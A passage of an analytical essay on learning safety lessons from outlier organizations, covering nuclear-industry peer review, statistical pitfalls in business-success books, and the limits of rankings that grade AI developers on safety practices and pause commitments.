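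Utilities let competitors' staff inspect them because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, helped end hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors. Insurance is another reason. Jack Devanney, a blogger who strongly favors INPO, notes that under American liability law the plants in effect insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

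These incentives seem weaker for newcomers, who resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. In July, TerraPower, which was not among the nine, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

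It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the plants. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, credits it with today's high standards and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT modeling study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But every utility joined, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to INPO, the utilities' culture, the regulator and a change in the rules, without separating their effects. Because the ratings are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether highly rated plants go on to have fewer problems.

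Nieh has defended a plan to reduce the NRC's own inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is strong. If those inspections contribute to the industry's good safety record, reducing them could make the plants more dangerous for years before anyone noticed.

### Whether safety culture predicts performance

Researchers have tested one claim of the high-reliability school, that an organization's culture affects its safety. A review for the NRC found less evidence for this in nuclear plants than in chemical plants. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, later surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 sites, covering 97 percent of American nuclear plants. For each site, they compared the average answers with 11 measures of performance in the same year and a year later. The measures included emergency shutdowns, human errors,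 injuries, inspection findings and complaints to the regulator.

Sites with better survey scores did better on several of these measures, and the correlations were statistically significant. The survey is much better evidence than visits to a few admired plants, because it included nearly all plants, good and bad. The researchers had expected these correlations based on studies in other industries. Three earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. Squaring those figures shows that culture can statistically account for 5 to 15 percent of the differences in accident rates.

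Morrow and colleagues expected correlations between culture and safety of 0.2 to 0.3 in size. At 0.3, a plant with an above-average culture would have about a 60 percent chance of above-average safety, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A correlation of that size is useful to a regulator choosing where to look first, but far too weak to certify any one plant as safe. With 63 sites, the 95 percent confidence interval would also be wide, from about 0.06 to 0.51.

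Some of the measures overlap with the survey questions. Workers who do not trust their managers will probably give the culture a low score and also take their complaints to the regulator. Inspectors who already think a plant is badly run may blame more of its faults on poor habits, which is the halo effect again. Emergency shutdowns are more convincing because the count does not depend on anyone's opinion. Comparing the survey with the following year's results helps a little to show which caused which, but a plant in trouble one year is often still in trouble the next, and its staff know about the trouble when they answer the survey.

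Studies that follow organizations over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. In another study, lasting five years, workers' safety behavior predicted the next year's accidents, but their group's shared attitudes did not. The meta-analyses also found that culture correlates more strongly with how safely workers say they behave (0.43 to 0.61) than with accidents, perhaps partly because the same people answer the questions about culture and behavior.

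If the true correlation were 0.3, a similar survey of twenty AI developers would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant result.

### What AI authors have taken from this research

*Unsafe at any AUC* draws on high-reliability research to recommend that AI companies investigate small anomalies before they add up to an accident, have people with overlapping duties check one another's work, and reward maintenance as well as new features. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors review a developer's safety culture along with its models.

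*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. A company can tell its staff to speak up and appoint an official critic, yet change nothing. In experiments, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was an exercise. Engineers warned against launching *Challenger* in the cold, but their managers overruled them. An organization needs to agree beforehand that certain warnings have the authority to stop the work, instead of reopening the argument each time.

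The sailor on the flight deck had that kind of authority, but Leveson and colleagues point out that junior crew could use it only to call off a landing, which is almost always safe on the open sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer halt a training run, since a halted run is rarely dangerous. Letting any engineer shut down a model that hospitals or power companies depend on would require more care.

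## Books about excellent companies

Business writers can use public accounts and share prices to measure the success of thousands of companies every year, an advantage over researchers who study aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. Two best-selling management books used such data to pick outstanding companies and looked for what they had in common. The companies' later results are also public, so these books are the best-documented failure of outlier research.

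### *In Search of Excellence*

For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman started with 62 companies that business people, consultants, journalists and academics considered innovative and excellent. They screened these companies on six measures of growth, profitability and stock-market value between 1961 and 1980, and 43 passed. Peters and Waterman then reported eight traits that the companies shared:

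- a bias toward action
- closeness to customers
- room for individual initiative
- respect for employees as the source of productivity
- hands-on managers with clear values
- sticking to the business the company knows
- a simple structure with few head-office staff
- firm central values combined with freedom in everything else

Michelle Clayman (1987), an investment manager, checked how the companies did afterward in an article also called *In Search of Excellence*. She had complete data on 29 of them. For comparison, she picked 39 large companies that had ranked in the bottom third on all six measures. The table shows each group's averages. All are percentages except the ratio of market value to book value (the company's worth according to its accounts).

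| Measure | Excellent, 1976–80 | Excellent, 1981–85 | Weak, 1976–80 | Weak, 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in assets | 21.8 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Yearly growth in equity | 18.4 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Market value / book value | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Return on capital | 16.0 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Return on equity | 19.1 | 12.9 | 7.1 | −15.1 |
| Return on sales | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

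The excellent companies got worse on every measure. Regression to the mean would cause a decline like this, but it should also have raised the weak companies' profits, and those fell too. (One disastrous company, Allis-Chalmers, accounts for the −15.1. Without it, the weak companies' return on equity in 1981–85 averages 4.3 percent, still lower than before.) The recession of the early 1980s probably hurt both groups. The better evidence of regression to the mean is that the excellent companies' lead in return on equity shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 9, leaving out Allis-Chalmers.

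More startlingly, Clayman found that over the five years to 1985, shares in the weak companies beat the S&P 500 index by 12.4 percent a year, while shares in the excellent companies beat it by only 1.1 percent. This is weak evidence about management, because a share price already reflects what investors expect. Shares in a well-run company will do badly if investors paid too much for them. The result also depends heavily on one toy maker, Hasbro, without which the weak companies would have beaten the index by about 7 percent a year.

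In *Excellence Revisited*, Clayman (1994) looked at 1988–92 and did not find the same share-price result. The good companies' shares beat the index, while the poor companies' shares lagged it. The good companies' financial ratios got worse again, however, so that finding is more reliable than the share-price result.

### *Good to Great*

Jim Collins set a more demanding standard for *Good to Great* (2001). He writes that his team searched 1,435 established companies for any that had gone from ordinary results to share returns at least three times the market's over 15 years. They found 11, which averaged 6.9 times the market's return, equivalent to beating the market by about 14 percent a year.

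Capitalmind (2023) lists the five traits that Collins reported. The companies had humble but determined leaders, hired the right people before deciding on a direction, and faced unpleasant facts. They also focused on what they could do best, which Collins called the "hedgehog concept", and had a culture of discipline.

In 2008 Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt tested whether Collins's 11 companies had stayed great. According to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*, only one was still superior by Collins's measure, and none was after adjusting for risk. They also criticized how Collins chose the month in which each company's leap began. Being able to pick a different starting month for each company gives every company many chances to pass.

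Peter Klein (2008), in a blog post also called *Good to Great*, quotes a second study from the same year, by Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck. They found that the companies' long-term share returns did not differ significantly from the average S&P 500 company's. They also pointed out that the 11 companies ranked 202nd on average in the Fortune 500, but that list ranks companies by revenue, which is a measure of size rather than quality.

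The longest follow-up is McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?*, which also covers Collins's earlier book, *Built to Last* (1994). In the 15 years to 2016, the *Good to Great* companies beat the index by 2.6 percent, apparently per year, which is respectable but far below 14 percent. Across the three books, eight companies beat the index by more than 5 percent and twice as many trailed it by that much. Almost all of the lead came from Wal-Mart, Intel and Philip Morris. Three of the companies went bankrupt, including Circuit City, which had the highest return of Collins's 11.

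Companies can lose their lead even if they keep doing everything right. In *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, the business professor Phil Rosenzweig gives the example of General Motors. Its cars improved between the 1980s and 2005, but its share of the American market fell from 35 percent in 1990 to 25 percent in 2005 because its rivals improved faster. Safety is different because if every AI developer copied a practice that prevents accidents, all of them would be safer, even though none would gain a lead. The failure of business-success formulas therefore doesn't prove that safety practices are impossible to copy.

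### Collins's comparison companies

Collins avoided the mistake of studying only successes. Principus' *Jim Collins* describes his study of 28 companies: the 11 great ones, 11 direct comparisons, and 6 that improved but did not sustain the improvement.

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, illustrates that mistake by telling his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, according to Krakovsky (2004). He adds that many popular books advise companies to focus on one core business, though Kodak and Xerox struggled after doing so. Collins would have noticed a trait that all companies shared, because he had comparison companies.

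*Good to Great* could not show how often a trait leads to success, because Collins picked companies by their results. If all 11 great companies and a tenth of the other 1,424 had humble leaders, humility would look like a striking difference between the great companies and the companies Collins compared them with. Yet about 142 companies with humble leaders would not have become great, so only about 7 percent of all companies with humble leaders would have succeeded.

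Comparators also offer no protection if the winners were lucky, or if the researchers' knowledge of the results colored their view of each company.

### The missing failures

Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from companies that lasted or succeeded, when those that failed may have done the same things. Denrell analyzed it in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Failing companies go out of business or change course, so evidence of what they did becomes scarce. Books and the business press make this worse by concentrating on successes.

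Denrell's main point is that the missing failures make risky practices look good. Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 5 percent a year. Another 100 companies gamble, and half earn 15 percent while half lose 5 percent. Both strategies earn 5 percent on average. If the losing gamblers go out of business, an observer will find 50 gamblers earning 15 percent and 100 cautious companies earning 5 percent, and may conclude that gambling triples profits.

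Denrell had the idea during a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell realized that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since losing a fortune on a bad idea requires persisting with it and persuading others to fund it.

Collins's comparison companies only partly solve this problem. They had stayed ordinary or slipped back, so they could not show how many companies had followed the winners' strategies and collapsed. Clayman's sample of weak companies has a similar flaw, because she chose them from companies that were still in the S&P 500 several years later. She acknowledged the possible bias but thought it minor, since a fuller list would have added companies that had been bought out as well as some that had gone bankrupt.

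Survivorship bias is especially dangerous in a study of safety. A company that skips inspections saves money every year until it has an accident. If accidents destroy the companies that have them, the careless companies that survive will have clean records, and their costs will be lower than those of their careful rivals.

### The halo effect

Denrell also noticed that people describe the same behavior differently depending on how it turned out. They call a bold decision visionary if it works and reckless if it fails. This is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike identified in 1920. It is central to Rosenzweig's criticism of business books, and it may have influenced what hospital staff told Curry's team about their culture.

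Rosenzweig's best example is Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In the late 1990s, journalists and researchers praised its strategy, its skill at acquiring other companies and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, many of the same people criticized all three. He argues that Cisco had not changed much.

An experiment that Rosenzweig cites is more convincing because it rules out any real difference between the groups. American Management Association's *Blinded by the Halo Effect* (2019) describes how a researcher gave groups a task, then told some at random that they had done well and others that they had done badly, though all had done equally well. The groups told they had done well reported that they had been cohesive, motivated and good at communicating, while the others reported the opposite.

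This is a serious problem for research on culture, since the participants were describing something they had just experienced. Interviewing more employees would not help, because they all know how their company is doing, and neither would reading more business press articles. Good results can also produce the qualities that seem to explain them. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that Rosenzweig cited a University of Maryland study in which financial results predicted employee satisfaction better than the reverse.

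Some of the traits Collins identified look especially vulnerable to hindsight. A quiet chief executive may seem humble at a thriving company and weak at a failing one. After a company goes bankrupt, it is easy to see which unpleasant facts it should have faced. Documents from before the success would be safer evidence, because their writers did not know the results.

### Luck at the very top

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have an even chance of beating the median every year, whatever their managers do. After one year about 500 have succeeded, and after two years about 250 have succeeded both times. After ten years the expected number with a perfect record is

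1,000 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1

There is a 62 percent chance that at least one company will have beaten the median ten years in a row by luck alone. Its managers will probably have a sincere explanation for its success, and a visitor will find plenty to admire.

People seem to underestimate this kind of luck. *Learning in a noisy world* describes experiments in which participants saw identical examples of how to communicate. They considered an example more informative if they heard it had led to success, because they assumed lucky successes were rare.

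It usually still makes sense to learn from the best performers, who tend to be better than average as well as luckier. But Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the very top performers can be less able than those just below them. In their model, which *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains, early luck can lead to further success, as when a popular song gets more airplay. If the strength of this feedback varies more than ability does, the very top performers will mostly be those who benefited from the strongest feedback.

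A simpler case with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 900 steady companies have scores that average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Another 100 volatile companies are worse on average, at 50, but have a standard deviation of 30. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, about two companies will score above 110, and both will almost certainly be volatile. Among companies that score between 70 and 80, more than nine in ten will be steady, so an investigator looking for good habits to copy would do better to study companies in that range.

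Liu and Tsay studied 8,297 acts in the American music charts. Acts with a top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. The acts whose next single was predicted to do best had reached between 22nd and 30th. Regression to the mean alone would bring the top acts closer to the average but still leave them ahead of the acts just below them.

It is less clear how far this applies to companies' safety, since an accident-free year does not spread by word of mouth. But small organizations are volatile in the same sense, like the small veterans' facilities, so one can easily top a safety ranking.

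### How many winners exceed chance

This does not mean that all success is luck. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) used data on American companies from 1965 to 2008 to estimate how much success could be due to luck.

The coin-toss model is too simple, because a company that does well one year is likely to do well the next. Henderson and colleagues instead used a Markov chain, in which all companies at the same level of performance have the same odds of moving to any given level the following year. This model allows good years to come in runs but assumes no lasting differences between companies. They then compared the number of long-term winners in the model with the number in the real data.

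*Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009) gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. Of 856 companies with 11 years of data, 45 ranked in the top tenth at least five times. The model predicted that 37 would do so by chance, so each of the 45 had about an 82 percent chance of being a false positive. If each year had been independent of the last, chance would have produced only about two such companies. An analysis that ignored the tendency of good years to follow good years would therefore make nearly all 45 look exceptional.

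But the 82 percent is better understood as the probability that a winner had no lasting advantage. A company that was well run for five years and then lost its best people would fit the chance model, even though skill explained its good years.

The published paper concludes that there are more long-term winners than chance would produce, but that false positives are common enough to fool many observers. In Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, Raynor writes that fewer than 350 of more than 25,000 companies had records that could be distinguished from luck. A company needed at least ten years in the top tenth to stand out. No AI developer has ten years of comparable safety results.

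Raynor and Ahmed then studied these statistically exceptional companies, which were chosen more carefully than those in any earlier success study. Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013) reports that they found no consistent pattern of behavior in more than five years of research. Customer focus, innovation and risk-taking were about as common among average companies as among great ones. In confectionery, for example, Wrigley had an outstanding record and Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory an average one, but both had grown without relying on acquisitions. Raynor and Ahmed eventually settled on broader rules, such as competing on quality before price. They reached these rules only after their earlier ideas had failed, so the rules need testing on other companies.

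### Success stories as hypotheses

Defenders of these books can reply that they offer ideas to consider, not proven formulas, and even some critics accept this. Raynor, Ahmed and Henderson, whom MBA Depot quotes, recommend treating success studies as inspiration instead of as how-to manuals. Resnick has a "high regard" for Collins's ideas and doubts only that financial data can establish them. Smunt used *Good to Great* to organize strategy discussions at his business school and thought it helped.

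This is a fair defense of the books as brainstorming, but they promised more. It works as a defense of the research only if someone tests the hypotheses and is willing to drop the ones that fail. *In Search of Excellence Ten Years Later* partly did this by comparing 19 of the "excellent" companies with 50 others, and it found differences on 22 items related to Peters and Waterman's eight principles. This is better evidence than anecdote, but it tests the principles partly on the kind of company that inspired them, and it cannot show whether the practices or the profits came first.

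Bradley's team also began with 11 outstanding organizations, but unlike Collins it then tested its ideas on a large random sample. Its ideas were also easier to test, since researchers can establish whether one phone call summons the whole team much more easily than whether a chief executive is humble.

For a comparable test of Collins's five traits, researchers would have to define the traits clearly enough that a company could be found to lack them. Raters who did not know the companies' results would score a large, representative sample, using records from the start of the period. The researchers would then follow every company, including those that went bankrupt, and compare results over the next decade.

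Such a test could also settle an argument in the comments on Klein's blog post. One reader asked whether the 11 companies still followed the practices Collins had praised, since their decline would prove little if they had stopped. Klein replied that Collins had chosen the companies for their financial results and had not controlled for changes in leaders or practices either. Both were right. The follow-up studies show that Collins's list was a poor guide to future winners, but they did not measure the companies' practices, so they cannot show whether the practices work.

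## What rankings of AI developers by safety practice can show

Collins could compare 1,435 companies by their share prices. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how much harm each AI developer's models do, so the main rankings of developers rely mostly on process measures, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release or protects employees who report problems. These rankings are an obvious place to look for outliers.

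### How the rankings work

The best-known ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Only the current harms domain is mainly about results.

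The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

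SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, scored only the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Overall scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update to its ratings, and they cover a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has replaced.

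Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, the average company met 16, and Apple met 4. Some indicators were easy to meet. For example, companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the ones on watermarking.

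The table compares the results and adds the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A dash means the ranking did not cover the company.

| Company | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
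| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | – |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | – |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | – |
| G42 | – | – | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | – | – | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | – | – | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | – | – | 8% | 43% |

### Whether any company stands apart

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column. The rankings also agree fairly well further down. For the eight companies that both SaferAI and the White House study cover, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.85.

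However, none of the leaders is far ahead of the other companies. Anthropic's score in the July 2026 index is 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the nine companies. If nine scores follow a bell curve, the highest is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so Anthropic is about where we would expect the top company. The same is true of the top company in SaferAI's ranking (1.8 standard deviations above average, when about 1.6 is typical for the best of 12) and in the White House study (1.5, when about 1.8 is typical for the best of 16). This does not mean that the leaders were merely lucky, since some company will come first in any group whose members differ.

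The largest gap in the index is between third and fourth place, where the score drops from 2.01 to 1.32, so the leaders are more accurately described as a group of three than as one outlier.

The order within that group is also uncertain. In the White House study, OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator out of 30, and the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about seven. SaferAI put Anthropic ahead by one percentage point. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 in the index is about one grade step, such as from C+ to B−. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether most reviewers put Anthropic first or a few high grades raised its average.

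### Shared evidence and missing evidence

The agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied for its safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. All the rankings also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company could do well in every ranking by publishing excellent policies that it ignored.

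A ranking based on documents could reward a company for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its safety tests, even though its framework promised to share the results. They also acknowledge that a careful company with sparse documents would get a low score.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), because companies rarely disclose this. Wang and colleagues tried to score this protection, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero may reflect weak security or a sensible decision not to disclose security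 measures.

A few indicators are only loosely connected to safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company might have declined to do either.

SaferAI's narrower method puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 could have scored well without favoritism, because people who help write a policy will naturally include what they think a good policy should contain, and SaferAI's criteria give credit for the same things.

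The companies also work under different constraints, which makes it harder to find a true outlier. Chinese developers respond more to draft laws and government standards than to voluntary pledges, so the institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalizes developers that release their weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a fair point about some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral has not.

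### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The institute has published four editions of the index, starting in November 2024 with six companies, and Anthropic has come first every time. For the eight companies in both of the last two editions, the correlation between their results was about 0.96. Results for the veterans' clinics were much less stable from year to year.

Almost all of that stability comes from the gap between the top three companies and the others. Among the lower five, the correlation was only about 0.14. Their scores in December 2025 were within 0.19 of one another, so their order meant little and small changes could move a company several places. Meta gained 0.22 and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 and fell from fourth to seventh.

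Neither change necessarily means that safety changed. Meta climbed the ranking because its grades improved for its safety framework, governance and information sharing, but its grade for current harms, the domain closest to results, fell from D+ to D−. The institute had just added an indicator for major safety incidents, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

xAI already had an F for current harms. It lost ground mainly on governance, where it went from D to F, and on information sharing, where it went from C to D. It had also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. Some of its fall may reflect less disclosure rather than less care, although reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

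### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any company has made on each of their 65 criteria. With the usual weights, this ceiling is 54 percent, which is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score.

This amounts to looking for outliers one practice at a time. Some companies with poor overall scores have some of the best individual practices. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 16 percent overall but 75 percent on one criterion for risk culture, because its framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10 percent overall but 90 percent for giving its board or a risk committee the final say. G42 scored 90 percent for committing to annual outside audits.

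On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). An investigator who visited only the overall leaders would miss the ideas behind those scores.

The peer ceiling is good evidence that companies are willing to put stronger commitments in writing, but much weaker evidence that those commitments are practical or effective. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Companies' promises may also address different dangers. METR notes that the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

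Taking the highest of 12 scores also makes the ceiling too high, because generous marking will have raised some of the highest scores. Suppose all 12 companies deserved 20 percent on every criterion, but the marks varied around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest mark on each criterion would average about 36 percent, and that would be the peer ceiling even though no company was better than any other. The true ceiling is therefore probably somewhat below 54 percent, though errors in marking cannot explain the whole gap, since some companies commit to outside audits and others never mention them.

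The ceiling also varies by subject. For risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. For risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the ceiling is 39 percent and the median is 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks or nuclear plants, but that good methods for analyzing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet.

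For some criteria, no framework sets a good example to copy. All 12, for example, scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### Choosing winners by their practices

The top three companies in the index all test their models for dangerous capabilities, work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. The reviewers gave them high grades partly because they had these practices, so it would be circular to conclude from their rankings that the practices make a developer safe.

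A statistical test would have the same problem. Suppose that a total score is the sum of k unrelated indicators, each with the same standard deviation, s. The covariance between one indicator and the total is s², because the total includes that indicator and the others are unrelated to it. The total has a standard deviation of s√k. The correlation between the indicator and the total is therefore

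s² / (s × s√k) = 1/√k

With 37 indicators, each would have a correlation of 0.16 with the total even if none of them had anything to do with safety. With six domains, each domain's correlation with the total would be 0.41.

The investigator could remove a practice from the total before testing it, so that the practice isn't compared partly with itself. But the rest of the total would still consist mostly of other practices, so a positive result would show that companies with one safety practice tend to have others, perhaps because they have larger policy teams. Reviewers' opinions could produce the same pattern, since reviewers know which company they are grading, and their impression of it in one domain may affect their grades in the next.

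Bradley's team avoided this circularity because it collected data on treatment times separately from its survey of practices, so a fast hospital could turn out to have none of the practices suspected of speeding treatment. A study of AI developers also needs to measure safety outcomes separately from practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the related point to customers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

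### The trouble with nine companies

Even with a separate measure of safety, nine companies would be too few for a convincing test. The smallest correlation that reaches the usual 5 percent significance level in a sample of n companies is

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the critical value from a standard statistical table. For nine companies, t is 2.36 and r is about 0.67. A practice would have to account for 44 percent of the differences in safety (0.67 squared is about 0.44) before the test could detect it reliably enough to call it significant. With the 365 hospitals in Bradley's survey, a correlation of 0.10 would be enough.

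Most single practices probably have much smaller effects. If the true correlation were 0.3, the most that Morrow and colleagues expected for safety culture at nuclear plants, a study of nine developers would have about a 12 percent chance of finding a significant correlation, positive or negative. Any significant positive estimate would be at least 0.67, more than twice the true correlation. Researchers would need about 85 developers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

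Combining the index's four editions would not solve this. The same companies reappear with similar scores, so nine companies graded four times provide far less information than 36 different companies.

Simple comparisons of who does what can also mislead. There are 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine. If exactly three companies have a practice, and which three is a matter of chance, they will be the top three once in 84 times. One such match might look impressive. But if an investigator checks 37 unrelated practices of this kind, the chance of at least one perfect match is

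1 − (83/84)³⁷ ≈ 36 percent

Real practices are correlated, so a company that publishes one policy is likely to publish others. This makes a false match less likely overall, but when one occurs, several others may occur with it. Five practices that only the top three companies share may therefore all result from one coincidence.

Whistleblowing policies illustrate both the small numbers and the circularity. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies that have published one, and they also rank first and second in the index. Two companies picked at random would be the top two one time in 36. But the policy counts toward the ranking, and the index has 36 other indicators that could also have matched the ranking by chance.

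### Weaker promises to pause

An average can also hide a change in one practice that matters more than the others. A promise to stop development when safeguards are inadequate may matter more because it is meant for the most dangerous situations.

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment that the company would pause regardless of what others did. The Future of Life Institute describes the new commitment as one to consider pausing, depending on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling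 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's earlier policy was also conditional. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival developed equally dangerous models without similar protections. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

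The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's third framework allowed it to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's added risk with the risk competitors' models already posed. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements of what it would do. Neither company clearly explained its changes, whereas Anthropic published detailed reasons for dropping its pause commitment.

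A serious argument for such changes is that a company that stops while the others continue may lose its influence without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes an opposing danger, that weaker commitments speed up development, which gives every company more reason to weaken its commitments again. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether rivals would slow down too, and a company's promise to pause may affect what they do.

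Unlike the mothers in the Vietnamese villages, a developer that adopts this practice alone may lose out, as customers and staff leave for companies that keep going. So even an effective practice might not spread without an agreement or a law.

The index's scores show little sign of this change. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between December 2025 and July 2026, although the company dropped its pause commitment in that period. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", while others credited the company with detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports. The panel had also gained a member. The higher average may be a reasonable judgment of the whole framework, but someone choosing outliers by their grades would not learn that the leader had just given up one of its strongest commitments.

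### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic has the best claim to be an outlier on safety practices. It leads five of the index's six domains and is the only one of the nine companies to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a specification of how they should behave. SaferAI found that it was the only company with a clearly described executive in charge of its safety framework, and the only one with a clear oversight body besides its board.

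The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up a contract to keep a limit is more persuasive than a policy document. The same report includes criticism of Anthropic's other military work, so reviewers did not treat the refusal as conclusive.

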